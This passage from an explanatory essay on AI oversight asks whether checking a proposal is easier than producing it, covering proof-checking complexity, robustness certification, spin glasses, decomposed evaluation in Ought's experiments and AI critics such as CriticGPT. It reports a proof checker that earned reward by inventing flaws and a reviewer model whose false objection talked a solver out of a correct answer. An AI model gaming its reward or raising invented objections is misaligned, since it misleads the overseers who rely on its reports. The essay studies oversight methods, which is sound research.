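7. Contradiction. (From 5 and 6)

All four premises are true if all three people come, so the contradiction must come from an invalid step. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (Li, Li and Ren, 2024) describes a way to find that step by working backwards from the contradiction. Line 7 is false and cites lines 5 and 6. If everyone comes, line 5 is true and line 6 is false, so the search moves to line 6. Line 6 cites lines 3 and 4, which are both true. A valid step never leads from true lines to a false one, so line 6 is the mistake. (The correct conclusion was "Bob isn't coming or Ann is coming".) The search finds the mistake without checking lines 1 and 2.

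This is an example of local search, which reaches a solution through repeated small improvements. A delivery driver who swaps two stops whenever that shortens the route will eventually reach a route that no swap improves, because there are only finitely many routes. Total search problems of this kind make up the class PLS, short for polynomial local search. Each improvement is easy to find, but Harsha and colleagues note that reaching a solution may take exponentially many of them. In the backward walk, an "improvement" is a move to an earlier false line, and the walk must end because the line numbers can't go down forever.

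A search that must end can still take far too long when the proof has 2¹⁰⁰ lines. Li and colleagues also prove that finding the wrong line is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PLS. They turn any PLS problem into a false resolution proof in which most lines assert a contradiction and cite an earlier line that also asserts one. Line 1,000,000 might cite line 731,204, which cites line 98,113, and so on. These steps are all valid, because a contradiction follows from a contradiction. The mistake is at the far end of the chain, where a line derives a contradiction from a premise that isn't contradictory.

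If the evaluator can only ask for lines and can't look inside the circuit, researchers can prove that no method always finds the mistake in a few questions. If it can study the circuit, there might be a shortcut. Most experts think no general shortcut exists, but Göös and colleagues note that proving this would also prove that P and NP differ.

The shape of the proof also matters. In a balanced tree of 2¹⁰⁰ lines, where each line rests on two others, the walk from the conclusion to a premise takes about 100 steps, but in a single long chain it might take 2¹⁰⁰. The evaluator also needs a way to tell whether any given line is true. In the example, they can do this by supposing that everyone comes. Without that assumption, an evaluator who knew that line 7 was wrong couldn't tell whether to suspect line 5 or line 6.

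A proof can be wrong even when its conclusion is true. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many lines to prove the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Any shorter resolution proof of the principle must therefore contain an invalid step. An evaluator can reject such a proof by its length alone, but that doesn't help much in finding the mistake. Li and colleagues show that finding an invalid step, when one can only query the proof, is at least as hard as the problems in PLS.

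### A claim that nothing breaks the design

Often a proposal comes with a claim that it works on every input but no proof. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied this case for neural networks that classify images. Their networks use addition, multiplication by constants and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is robust on a given photo if every image within a set distance of the photo receives the same label as the photo. A counterexample is an image within that distance that receives a different label.

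| Task | Logical form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find an altered image that changes the label | There is an image that breaks the network | NP-complete |
| Certify that no such image exists | Every nearby image keeps the label | coNP-complete |
| Find settings that make the network robust | There are settings such that every nearby image keeps the label | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

Finding an attack is hard in the worst case because a network of this kind can compute any logical formula. One can build a network that changes its label exactly when the input satisfies a given formula, so finding an input that breaks the network amounts to solving satisfiability. Designing a robust network requires finding settings that withstand every possible attack. This "exists–for all" problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level above NP. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ would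 stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

Finding a working design by brute force is harder than checking one design because the search may have to repeat the check for every possible design. Suppose a design has 20 yes-or-no settings and its input has 20 bits. Testing one design on every input takes 2²⁰ runs, about a million, while testing all the designs this way takes 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

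This supports Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, provided that generating means producing a design that is unbreakable. Checking one design is never harder in this sense than finding a good one, and is probably easier. But a proposer can produce a design without ensuring that it is unbreakable, much as an amateur can design a cipher without analysing it. If the proposer picks the network's settings at random, or trains the network only until it survives the attacks its developers know about, evaluating the design may be harder than generating it.

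Asking the proposer for a proof, as Kosoy's argument suggested, helps only when a short proof exists. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow observed in 1979 that if NP and coNP differ, every proof system leaves some true statements of this form without a short proof. So although a single image can prove that a network is broken, any proof that a network is sound may be too long for anyone to read.

These results concern the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi chose networks for their proofs without asking whether training would produce them. They also ran experiments on small networks trained on two standard sets of images. For each image, they compared the exact distance to the nearest breaking input with the shortest distance found by a pool of seven ordinary attacks. These attacks are quick but can miss the nearest breaking input, yet the distance they found was on average only 2% to 5% too large.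 That result may not hold for much larger networks.

The order of difficulty can also be reversed, so that the attacker faces a harder problem than the defender. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence called Counter-Attack that checks each image as it arrives instead of making the network robust in advance. It attacks the network around that image and raises an alarm if a small change would alter the label. If this attack is exact, the defender solves an NP-hard problem for each image, while someone trying to get past the defence with larger changes faces a Σ₂ᴾ-hard one. This is like Christiano's suggestion that an evaluator can refuse doubtful cases. Counter-Attack is practical only where users can tolerate refusals and a search on every input.

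### Good answers that nobody can certify

A design that survives every attack is hard both to find and to certify. In other problems, a nearly perfect answer is easy to find, and only certifying it seems hard.

One example involves formulas made of random clauses such as "p or not q or r". Such a clause fails for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so flipping a coin for each variable satisfies about seven-eighths of the clauses. When clauses greatly outnumber variables, almost no formula allows a noticeably better result, so coin flips are nearly optimal. But even certifying that at least one clause must fail appears hard unless the number of clauses is much larger than n³ᐟ², where n is the number of variables. For 10,000 variables, that means many more than a million clauses. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained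 PCA Problems*, give this as an earlier example of the gap they found in spin glasses.

A spin glass is a disordered magnet. Physicists model it as n atoms, each pointing up or down, with a random number for every pair. A positive number favours the two atoms pointing the same way, a negative number favours opposite ways, and the size of the number sets the strength of the preference. The task is to choose directions that satisfy as many of these preferences as possible, weighted by strength. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where every atom interacts with every other, the best possible score approaches about 1.526 in suitable units as n grows.

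*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that almost always gets as close to the best score as one likes. For a fixed accuracy, its running time grows only as n², in proportion to the number of pairs. Certifying that no arrangement does much better requires a guaranteed upper limit on the score. A standard one is the largest eigenvalue of the table of random numbers, which is about 2. Bandeira and colleagues gave evidence that no quick algorithm can certify a lower limit. An algorithm can therefore find an arrangement scoring 1.52, which is almost the best possible, but the certificate cannot rule out one scoring 1.99.

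Certifying a limit is difficult because the certificate has to be right for every table of numbers, including very unlikely ones. Bandeira and colleagues describe how to hide in a random table an arrangement that scores almost 2, without changing any of the eigenvalues. A program that could certify a limit well below 2 for ordinary random tables would have to avoid certifying it for these altered ones. The program could therefore be used to tell the two kinds apart, which seems to be hard.

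Someone who knows the table is random doesn't need a certificate. The theory of the model gives the best score for nearly all random tables, so an arrangement scoring 1.52 is almost certainly close to optimal. Someone who received the table from a stranger can't rely on this, because the stranger might have hidden a better arrangement in it. Wentworth made a similar point about proposals from people and AI systems, arguing that knowing how a proposal came about can justify confidence in it when inspecting it can't.

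Both halves of the spin-glass result depended on assumptions. Montanari assumed a property that physicists had long expected, called full replica symmetry breaking. It means, roughly, that the possible degrees of resemblance between good arrangements of the same magnet form a range without gaps. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that there are no gaps at any temperature below the critical one. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extended this to zero temperature, which corresponds to the best arrangements. ChatGPT 5.6 wrote the proof of this extension.

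The search also takes less computation now. Montanari's guarantee left open how fast the work grows as the required accuracy increases. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model* (Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) relies on a consequence of the same property and gives an algorithm that gets within a fraction ε of the best score, once n is large enough, with work proportional to n²/ε. Halving the permitted error therefore only doubles the work. This excludes the work of computing some functions that the algorithm uses, which are the same for every table of a given size.

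The evidence that certification is hard has weakened. Bandeira and colleagues relied on the low-degree method, a rule of thumb for judging whether a quick algorithm can tell two kinds of random data apart. If no simple polynomial in the data can distinguish them, researchers infer that probably no quick algorithm can. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) shows that this inference doesn't always hold. Mao constructed random networks in which every small set of links looks exactly like coin flips, so simple polynomials can't distinguish them from networks made entirely by coin flips. But a calculation from linear algebra can tell them apart in time proportional to the size of the data, even with a little added noise.

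These networks come from specially designed error-correcting codes, and they don't provide a better certificate for spin glasses. *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2019) also gave some direct evidence of hardness by showing that one powerful certification method can't improve on 2. After refuting a related conjecture, *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) suggested that decades of failed attempts at a problem may be as good a sign of hardness as any. But researchers had put little effort into certifying spin glasses by 2019, when Bandeira and colleagues knew of only one earlier result. It is reasonable to think certification is harder than search here, but that conclusion is less safe than it looked when they wrote.

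### Making a flaw show up in spot checks

An evaluator may not have time to read all of a proof, even when it is written out in full. Suppose a proof has a million lines, one of them is wrong, and the evaluator can check only 1,000. If it picks lines at random, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the wrong one. It would need to check half a million lines to have a 50% chance.

Probabilistically checkable proofs solve this problem by spreading any error over the whole text. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and other computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, which shows that a proposer can rewrite any formal proof so that each spot check reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. If the original proof is correct and the proposer rewrites it properly, every check passes. If the claim has no valid proof of the stated length, at least half of the possible checks fail, whatever the proposer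 writes. Twenty independent checks would then all pass with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

The rewriting uses polynomials. For example, the proposer can encode ten numbers by finding the polynomial of degree at most 9 that passes through them, doing the arithmetic with remainders after division by the prime 1,009, and then making a table of its values at all 1,009 points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 9 can agree at no more than nine points, so changing even one of the ten numbers changes at least 1,000 of the 1,009 values. Comparing the old and new tables at one random point therefore reveals the difference with a probability of at least 99%. A full construction also has to check that the proposer's table comes from such a polynomial and that the numbers in it obey the rules of the proof.

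The proposer has to do this rewriting, and needs a complete formal proof to start from. An evaluator would have to read every line to do it, and could check the lines for errors along the way. No one can write out the new version of a proof with 2¹⁰⁰ lines, so researchers have turned to other methods for arguments of that size, such as debates between two AI systems. After a failed check, the evaluator knows to reject the submission but not which line of the original proof was wrong. That is enough for deciding whether to accept a claim but not for repairing it.

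The rewriting turns the rules of a proof into equations, so it doesn't work on an argument in ordinary language, which has no fixed rules. For example, no rule determines whether good behaviour in a thousand tests supports the conclusion that an AI system will behave well in use. Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether such a step follows. If the author overlooked a possible failure, the argument never mentions it, so there may be no faulty line for the rewriting to spread.

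Someone could translate the argument into a formal language, as proof assistants require, and then rewrite the result. But the translator would have to state the doubtful parts as premises. The checks test only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so they would not detect a false premise.

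## Splitting the search for flaws among many small checks

When no formal rule determines whether a step in an argument follows, a person can judge it. A decomposed evaluator divides the steps among many people or models, so none of them has to understand the whole proposal. Christiano's 2018 plan needed an evaluator like this.

### From a proposal to a verdict

Someone breaks the proposal into claims and lists under each claim the evidence or other claims that support it. This makes a tree with the main conclusion at the top. Each worker gets one claim with its immediate supports and judges how likely the claim is if the supports are true. Other workers check the supports in the same way. The evaluator then combines the verdicts. Under the weakest-link rule, the evaluator accepts the proposal only if every claim passes its check.

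Unlike an evaluator that samples steps at random, this one ensures that a checker sees every bad step. It also makes a false statement harder to overlook among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) found that this kind of oversight was the main cause of mistakes on a collection of scientific claims. When a model judged a claim whole, it tended to accept the claim even if one of its several parts was false. Splitting the claim exposed the false part.

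Suppose a town council receives this argument for keeping its library open at night without staff:

1. No more than 40 visitors came on any evening last year. (From the loan records, which count each borrower as a visitor.)
2. The doors can let out 20 people a minute. (From a fire drill.)
3. All the visitors could leave within one minute. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Thieves can't get in by cutting the power. (According to the lock's manual, nobody can open the doors without power.)
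5. Water from the sprinklers won't electrocute anyone. (According to the alarm's manual, it cuts the building's power as soon as it detects a fire.)
6. The library can safely stay open at night without staff. (From 3, 4 and 5.)

Line 3 contains a local flaw, one visible in a small part of the argument. Forty people leaving at 20 a minute need two minutes. The worker who checks this line can find the mistake by dividing 40 by 20, without knowing anything about libraries.

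The argument also has three global flaws, which workers can find only by comparing its parts or noticing that something is missing. One is a shift in the meaning of "visitors". The worker on line 1 confirms that the records show at most 40 borrowers, while the worker on line 3 takes "visitors" to mean everyone in the building. Both judgments are reasonable on their own, but people who come only to study don't borrow anything, and there could be a hundred of them.

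Another is a bad interaction. Lines 4 and 5 are both correct, but in a fire the alarm will cut the power and nobody will be able to open the doors. The worker on line 6 sees that the library is protected against thieves and electrocution, but doesn't see the two manuals.

The argument also leaves out what happens if a visitor collapses when nobody is there to help. This makes line 6 a bad step, so one worker is checking the step that contains the flaw. But to notice it, they have to think of a danger that the author didn't. Splitting the argument doesn't make that easier, and this worker knows less about the plan than someone who has read all of it.

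In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) measured how badly piecewise checking can do on a global flaw. They had a language model reorder the events in 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes so that the new order implied false causes. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the altered version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence.

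Zheng and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated an accurate summary above an altered one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 50% when it checked the facts one at a time and 64% when it compared the whole summary with the source. They then added a check on the order of events, which beat the existing piece-by-piece methods by more than 8 points. They could add this check because they already knew what kind of flaw to look for.

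The council could similarly ask a worker to compare every use of the word "visitor". Workers could also examine every pair of claims to catch interactions. But 1,000 claims make 499,500 pairs, and some flaws appear only when three claims are combined. There are about 166 million sets of three.

The evaluator can also have someone read the whole proposal. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which some models review the sections of a proof and others read the complete document, looking for definitions that change between sections, omitted cases and results that a later section uses under the wrong assumptions. One concrete fatal flaw is enough to reject the proof, no matter how many reviewers approve it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, stopping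 as soon as it detects an error. Four rounds take at most 15 checks.

When a capable reader is available, it makes sense to also have them read the whole solution. But people proposed decomposed evaluators partly for work that no trusted reader can understand as a whole, and global flaws are still a problem in that work.

### Ought's experiments

Ought first tested whether people could divide the work of producing answers. *solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment from late 2018 in which each person spent ten minutes on a programming problem before passing their notes and code to someone new. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read it. Groups made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a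 self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

In March 2019 Ought switched to dividing the evaluation of answers. *What we do and why* (Ought, 2019) gives four reasons. First, if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability with a crowd. Second, even fairly simple tasks had required enormous trees of subquestions. Third, training needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones, which worked examples don't provide. Fourth, evaluating is often easier than solving, which is the assumption in dispute.

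In Ought's 2019 experiments, a judge had to decide between two answers to a question about a music review but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which another judge chose between the experts' replies. The resulting trees of rounds still grew too large. After more than two months, 22 people had worked on 195 assignments in one tree without finishing it. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

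Ought used much smaller trees in its next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step at a time, never the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and one failed step was enough to reject the claim.

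| Evidence in the argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Subclaims backed by quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

With subclaims, the evaluator rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting everything. The researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the results, so these figures show the evaluator at its best. Under their best rule, a step failed if any judge rated it below about 23%, which nearly gave every judge a veto. When they instead required roughly three-quarters of the judges to rate a step above 50%, the evaluator accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and eight or nine of the 25 false ones (the published figures are slightly inconsistent).

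Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, rating even false claims above 50% on average. The results with and without subclaims were too close to show that adding them helped. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, so other people's arguments might give different results.

The researchers examined nine false claims that the evaluator had accepted under the looser rule. In eight of them, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's pleasure that the film was spreading, but none established that the reviewer was pleased because of the politics. The actual reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only by quoting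 the review, which contained no statement that this evidence was missing.

Other flaws depended on too much of the review to fit in a quotation. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by phrases that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but this was clear only from details scattered through the review. The same limit made true claims harder to support, because a reviewer may show that a film is good over several paragraphs without ever saying so in a passage short enough to quote.

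Ought suggested letting the second expert write objections in their own words, giving judges more practice, and using larger trees with simpler steps, but the experiment didn't test these changes. Ought later turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Its film-review experiment is therefore better evidence of where a decomposed evaluator goes wrong than of how well one could eventually work.

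### False alarms in a long argument

Splitting a proposal into smaller steps makes each step easier to judge, but it creates more chances to wrongly reject a sound proposal. Suppose a sound proposal has 1,000 steps and workers wrongly flag 1% of sound steps, or about ten in this case. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they flag none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. The weakest-link rule would therefore reject almost every sound proposal of this length. To accept nine out of ten, it would need workers who wrongly flag only about one sound step in 10,000.

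Now suppose one step is wrong, and the worker who checks it has a 90% chance of noticing. The evaluator will usually receive about eleven flags, ten of them false. The bad step is as likely to be caught as it would be in a short argument, but the evaluator can no longer infer much from the presence of flags.

Errors accumulate in a similar way when a system produces an answer in steps. In *factored cognition*, the AI research group EleutherAI tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on arithmetic with nested brackets. As the nesting went from one level to three, the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 39% to 17% when it worked step by step, and from 15% to 4% to 2% when it answered in one go. Splitting the problem into steps therefore helped, even though the errors accumulated.

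An evaluator can reduce false alarms by having several people judge each step. If five workers judge independently and a flag needs a majority, the expected number of false flags falls from ten to about 0.01. But a majority can also outvote the one person who has noticed a real flaw. If each worker has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, a majority of five will flag it only about 6% of the time. Letting any of the five raise a flag increases that to 67%, but also produces about 49 false flags. Ought's best rule had much the same effect, rejecting nearly all the false claims but also most of the true ones.

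It is usually better to let anyone raise a flag and then recheck each flag. If the second check dismisses 99% of false alarms, the original ten fall to an average of 0.1, and a sound proposal has about a 90% chance of passing. The evaluator repeats only about ten checks instead of a thousand.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains why a trained proof checker may need this second look. Its developers rewarded the checker for matching experts' scores, and it could earn the full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while inventing the flaws. So they trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws existed.

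The second check can also dismiss a real flaw. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) guards against this in a system that first rewrites a proof as separate components. The second model can dismiss a reported flaw only by quoting a passage from the original proof that correctly supplies what the rewritten version omitted or misstated, not by disputing the mathematical objection itself.

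### Deciding where to look

Rechecking the flags doesn't find flaws that nobody flagged. To find a global flaw, someone has to choose which parts to compare or think of what the author left out, and this can take as much insight as writing the proposal. Ought faced a version of this problem when planning its software, which had to decide which piece of work each person should see next. In the *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), an Ought staff member suggested asking the question-answering system itself to decide, and expected this kind of reasoning to be critical to "the promise and challenge of factored cognition".

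The natural fix is the one Christiano used for solutions that come from insight. A person or a trained model proposes flaws by intuition, without having to explain where they came from, and small checks establish which ones are real. Someone reading the library plan might suspect that visitors could get trapped in a fire. Two workers can then look up how the alarm affects the power and what the doors do without power.

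But a suspected flaw is also a proposal, and checking it may require someone to think of what is wrong with it. For example, the doors might have a manual release, but the release might be too high for a child to reach. Someone can settle that last objection by measuring the height, so the chain of objections ends there.

Whether the regress ends soon enough depends on how much shorter the questions get at each level. Suppose a proposal is 1,000 pages long, and checking anything longer than a page means considering five possible flaws in it. If describing each possible flaw takes a tenth as many pages as the text being checked, three levels lead to 125 one-page checks. If it takes half as many, getting down to a page takes ten levels and about ten million checks. If the descriptions don't get any shorter, the process never ends.

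Many suspected flaws quickly reduce to something small enough to check. An input that may crash a program is usually far shorter than the program, and running the program on it once shows whether it does. Other flaws are harder to check than anything in the original argument. Someone might object that once the library has no night staff, the council will find it easier to cut the day staff, and the library will close within ten years. To check this, the evaluator has to forecast a decade of local politics. Objections to a policy or a plan for controlling AI can easily be this hard to check.

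Intuition also has more chances to fail as the number of levels grows. If a correct verdict depends on someone thinking of the right consideration at every level, and someone does so 90% of the time at each level, the whole process succeeds 73% of the time with three levels and 35% with ten. The small checks can remove bad suggestions, but they don't help when nobody suggests the right consideration.

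Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether critiquing an answer is easier than producing one, and whether critiquing a critique is easier still. Some people answered multiple-choice questions, others critiqued those answers by comparing two of them, others compared two of those critiques, and so on. Everyone could see the earlier work. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at the next level. On an English test it rose from 49% to 67% over the same levels, and people generally took less time at higher levels.

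Some of this gain came from having more people work on each question. When Wen and colleagues used the same amount of effort to have people answer the mathematics questions directly and took a majority vote, accuracy was 86%, so the extra levels added about eight points.

The results were less clear when people judged AI models' work on questions that were harder for them. Critiques of critiques usually helped, but going one level higher lowered accuracy in three of four settings. It did so by only one to three answers out of 64, too few to show that higher levels stop helping. When models did all the critiquing, they gained little in most cases. The experiment also didn't test the hardest part of a flaw search, which is noticing a danger that a long plan fails to mention. People chose between four answers and had two attempts to compare, so they knew roughly where the disagreement was.

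### Whether people can divide hard problems

Wentworth thinks people are bad at dividing problems. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen why it would fail. He thinks most people in a bureaucracy are honestly trying to help, but that it's hard to find places where a problem splits cleanly and hard to explain each piece to someone who lacks the context.

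One commenter had seen this on engineering teams of about ten people, who all had to keep explaining their work to one another. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change an algorithm, and nobody would have noticed that if one person had known only about lasers and another only about algorithms. The commenter expected that replacing the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

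Wentworth also argued that delegation can't make up for not knowing whom to trust. Someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who is good at spotting frauds either. A large tree may also select for persuasive messages. If workers pass up whatever seems most important to them, the answer at the top may be the most compelling argument anyone produced, whether or not it is true. This could happen even if every worker is honest.

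He cited Ought's relay experiment as evidence. A participant had told him that one person would often ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. The experiment does show that dividing this kind of work is inefficient, but the groups solved some problems. One of the organisers thought the result was weak evidence about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused it. Rohin Shah had predicted that the relay would be extremely slow on one of the problems, and said he would have been considerably more optimistic if each person had 30 minutes.

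Shah also thought AI systems would avoid some of the problems of human organisations, because developers can work out one elaborate set of procedures and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but replied that if the plan depends on such procedures, its supporters should be testing them on people now. Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth was too confident, since economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to people's conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have.

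Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, defended decomposition by arguing that people already think this way. When they can't answer a question at once, they replace it with smaller ones that they can answer. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head splits the problem much as the workers in Ought's multiplication example did. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately.

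This is a good argument that hard thinking can be divided to some extent, but Harth concluded that HCH would still fall well short of superintelligence. A person thinking alone chooses questions as they go. Each answer helps them understand the problem a little better and so ask a better question next. If each answer increases their understanding by 10%, ten answers multiply it by 2.6, and a hundred by nearly 14,000. A worker with an hour can do this only a few times. They can ask other workers which question to ask next, but Harth thought that finding the right questions is about as hard as solving the problem. Workers also have to put everything they learn into words, and may leave out the detail that matters most to someone else.

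Harth was more hopeful about dividing an argument that already exists, because someone who understands it can do the dividing. In one example, Harth split a university-level proof in linear algebra into seven claims. One was that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which a judge can check with school algebra without knowing what the theorem means. An opponent in the example who also understands the proof points to the claim they dispute, so the judge doesn't have to check all seven or decide which looks suspicious.

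## Giving the search to a critic

Using an opponent like Harth's is the main reply to the claim that judging a proposal can take as much insight as inventing it. A critic searches the proposal for flaws, and the judge only confirms or rejects what the critic reports. The critic may be another copy of the model that wrote the proposal.

Suppose a model, the proposer, writes a program that averages a list of exam marks. The critic objects that the program divides by the number of marks, so it will crash if the list is empty. The judge runs the program on an empty list, and it crashes. Training then rewards the critic and penalises the proposer. Over many rounds, the critic should get better at finding flaws and the proposer better at avoiding them.

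This works only if the critic can find the flaw and the judge can tell a real flaw from an objection that sounds right but isn't. If the critic misses a flaw, the judge may take its silence for approval. If the judge accepts false objections, the critic can earn rewards by inventing them, and the proposer may abandon good work to escape criticism.

### Critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one OpenAI model to both write and criticise summaries, so the same knowledge was available for both tasks. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as where a story takes place. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom but did not mention that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

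The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Those who also saw up to eight criticisms from the model listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone.

People might list more flaws only because they believe whatever the model tells them. To test this, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in summaries they wrote and later check whether reviewers had found it. Reviewers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 73% of the flaws reported without help valid, and 71% of those reported with help. So the model helped people find more real flaws without making them much more gullible, though they still missed over half of the hidden ones. The task was also fairly easy, since it took people ten minutes at most.

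OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, then rated several criticisms of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could much more easily tell which criticisms had caught it. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, probably because raters often disagreed about which criticisms were good.

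CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, they showed the criticism to a second reviewer, who marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critic gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore found many flaws that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports didn't persuade the reviewer that anything was seriously wrong.

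A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to mention bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance in their critic, CriticGPT, by changing how strongly they favoured long lists of complaints, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training. People who edited CriticGPT's list wrote reviews about as thorough as its own, with fewer invented bugs. However, the programs were short, and the experiment didn't cover bugs spread across many lines, which a judge would find hardest to confirm.

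### Detecting a flaw without naming it

A model may detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question and chose the better one in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a criticism of each answer, and a person judged which criticism was more serious.

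For summaries and logic puzzles, choosing answers by the model's own estimate gave better results than choosing by its criticisms. The model seemed to have information about flaws that it didn't put into words, and for summaries this gap was no smaller in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, the criticisms worked better than the estimates. The researchers suggested that some of the gap might come from clues that no critic could usefully report. For example, a model might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries are often poor without having found a flaw in the summary it is judging.

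To check whether a critic has found the real error, researchers need flawed solutions whose errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones. A critic therefore fails if it accepts a flawed solution or rejects it for the wrong reason.

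A model can be good at telling whether a solution is flawed without being as good at naming the error. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as two stronger models, but it was worse than they were at naming the error. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. Another OpenAI model, o3, reached 79% when it could also see a correct solution, so models can recognise some of the errors they miss once they know how the solution should go.

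In medicine, the best model named the error 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The hardest cases were explanations with the right verdict on a program but the wrong reasons for it. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these, and human programmers in 26%. Both models and people seem to check an argument less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The newest models tested came out in the first half of 2025, so the scores understate what current critics can do.

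A critic built from the same model as the proposer may also share its mistakes. The experiment by Wen and colleagues on critiques of critiques gives some evidence of this, although its critics only had to give an answer of their own, without naming a flaw. On questions that it found hard, a model from Alibaba called Qwen2.5 14B did as follows:

| Answers the critic compared | Critic gave the right answer |
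|---|---|
| Both right | 98% |
| One right, one wrong | 56% |
| Both wrong | 1% |

The critic mostly repeated an answer it had been shown, and it did little better than chance at choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. Critiquing the critiques didn't help, because the next level had the same difficulty. When both of its inputs were wrong, it gave the right answer less than 2% of the time.

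People used the models' work better. On an English exam, they scored 34% on their own and 67% after reading another Qwen model's answers and its critiques of them. The model scored 52% for its answers and 62% for its critiques. So a judge can benefit from a critic that isn't very reliable, as long as the judge has some ability the critic lacks.

### Flaws that aren't there

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a critic that did harm. On a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17, a reviewing model objected that the solution had wrongly assumed that 17 sets of three points would give 17 different circles. The model that had solved the problem accepted the criticism and changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer often made the opposite mistake, restating the solution in polished language and declaring it correct. The researchers picked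 these examples because they were clear, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

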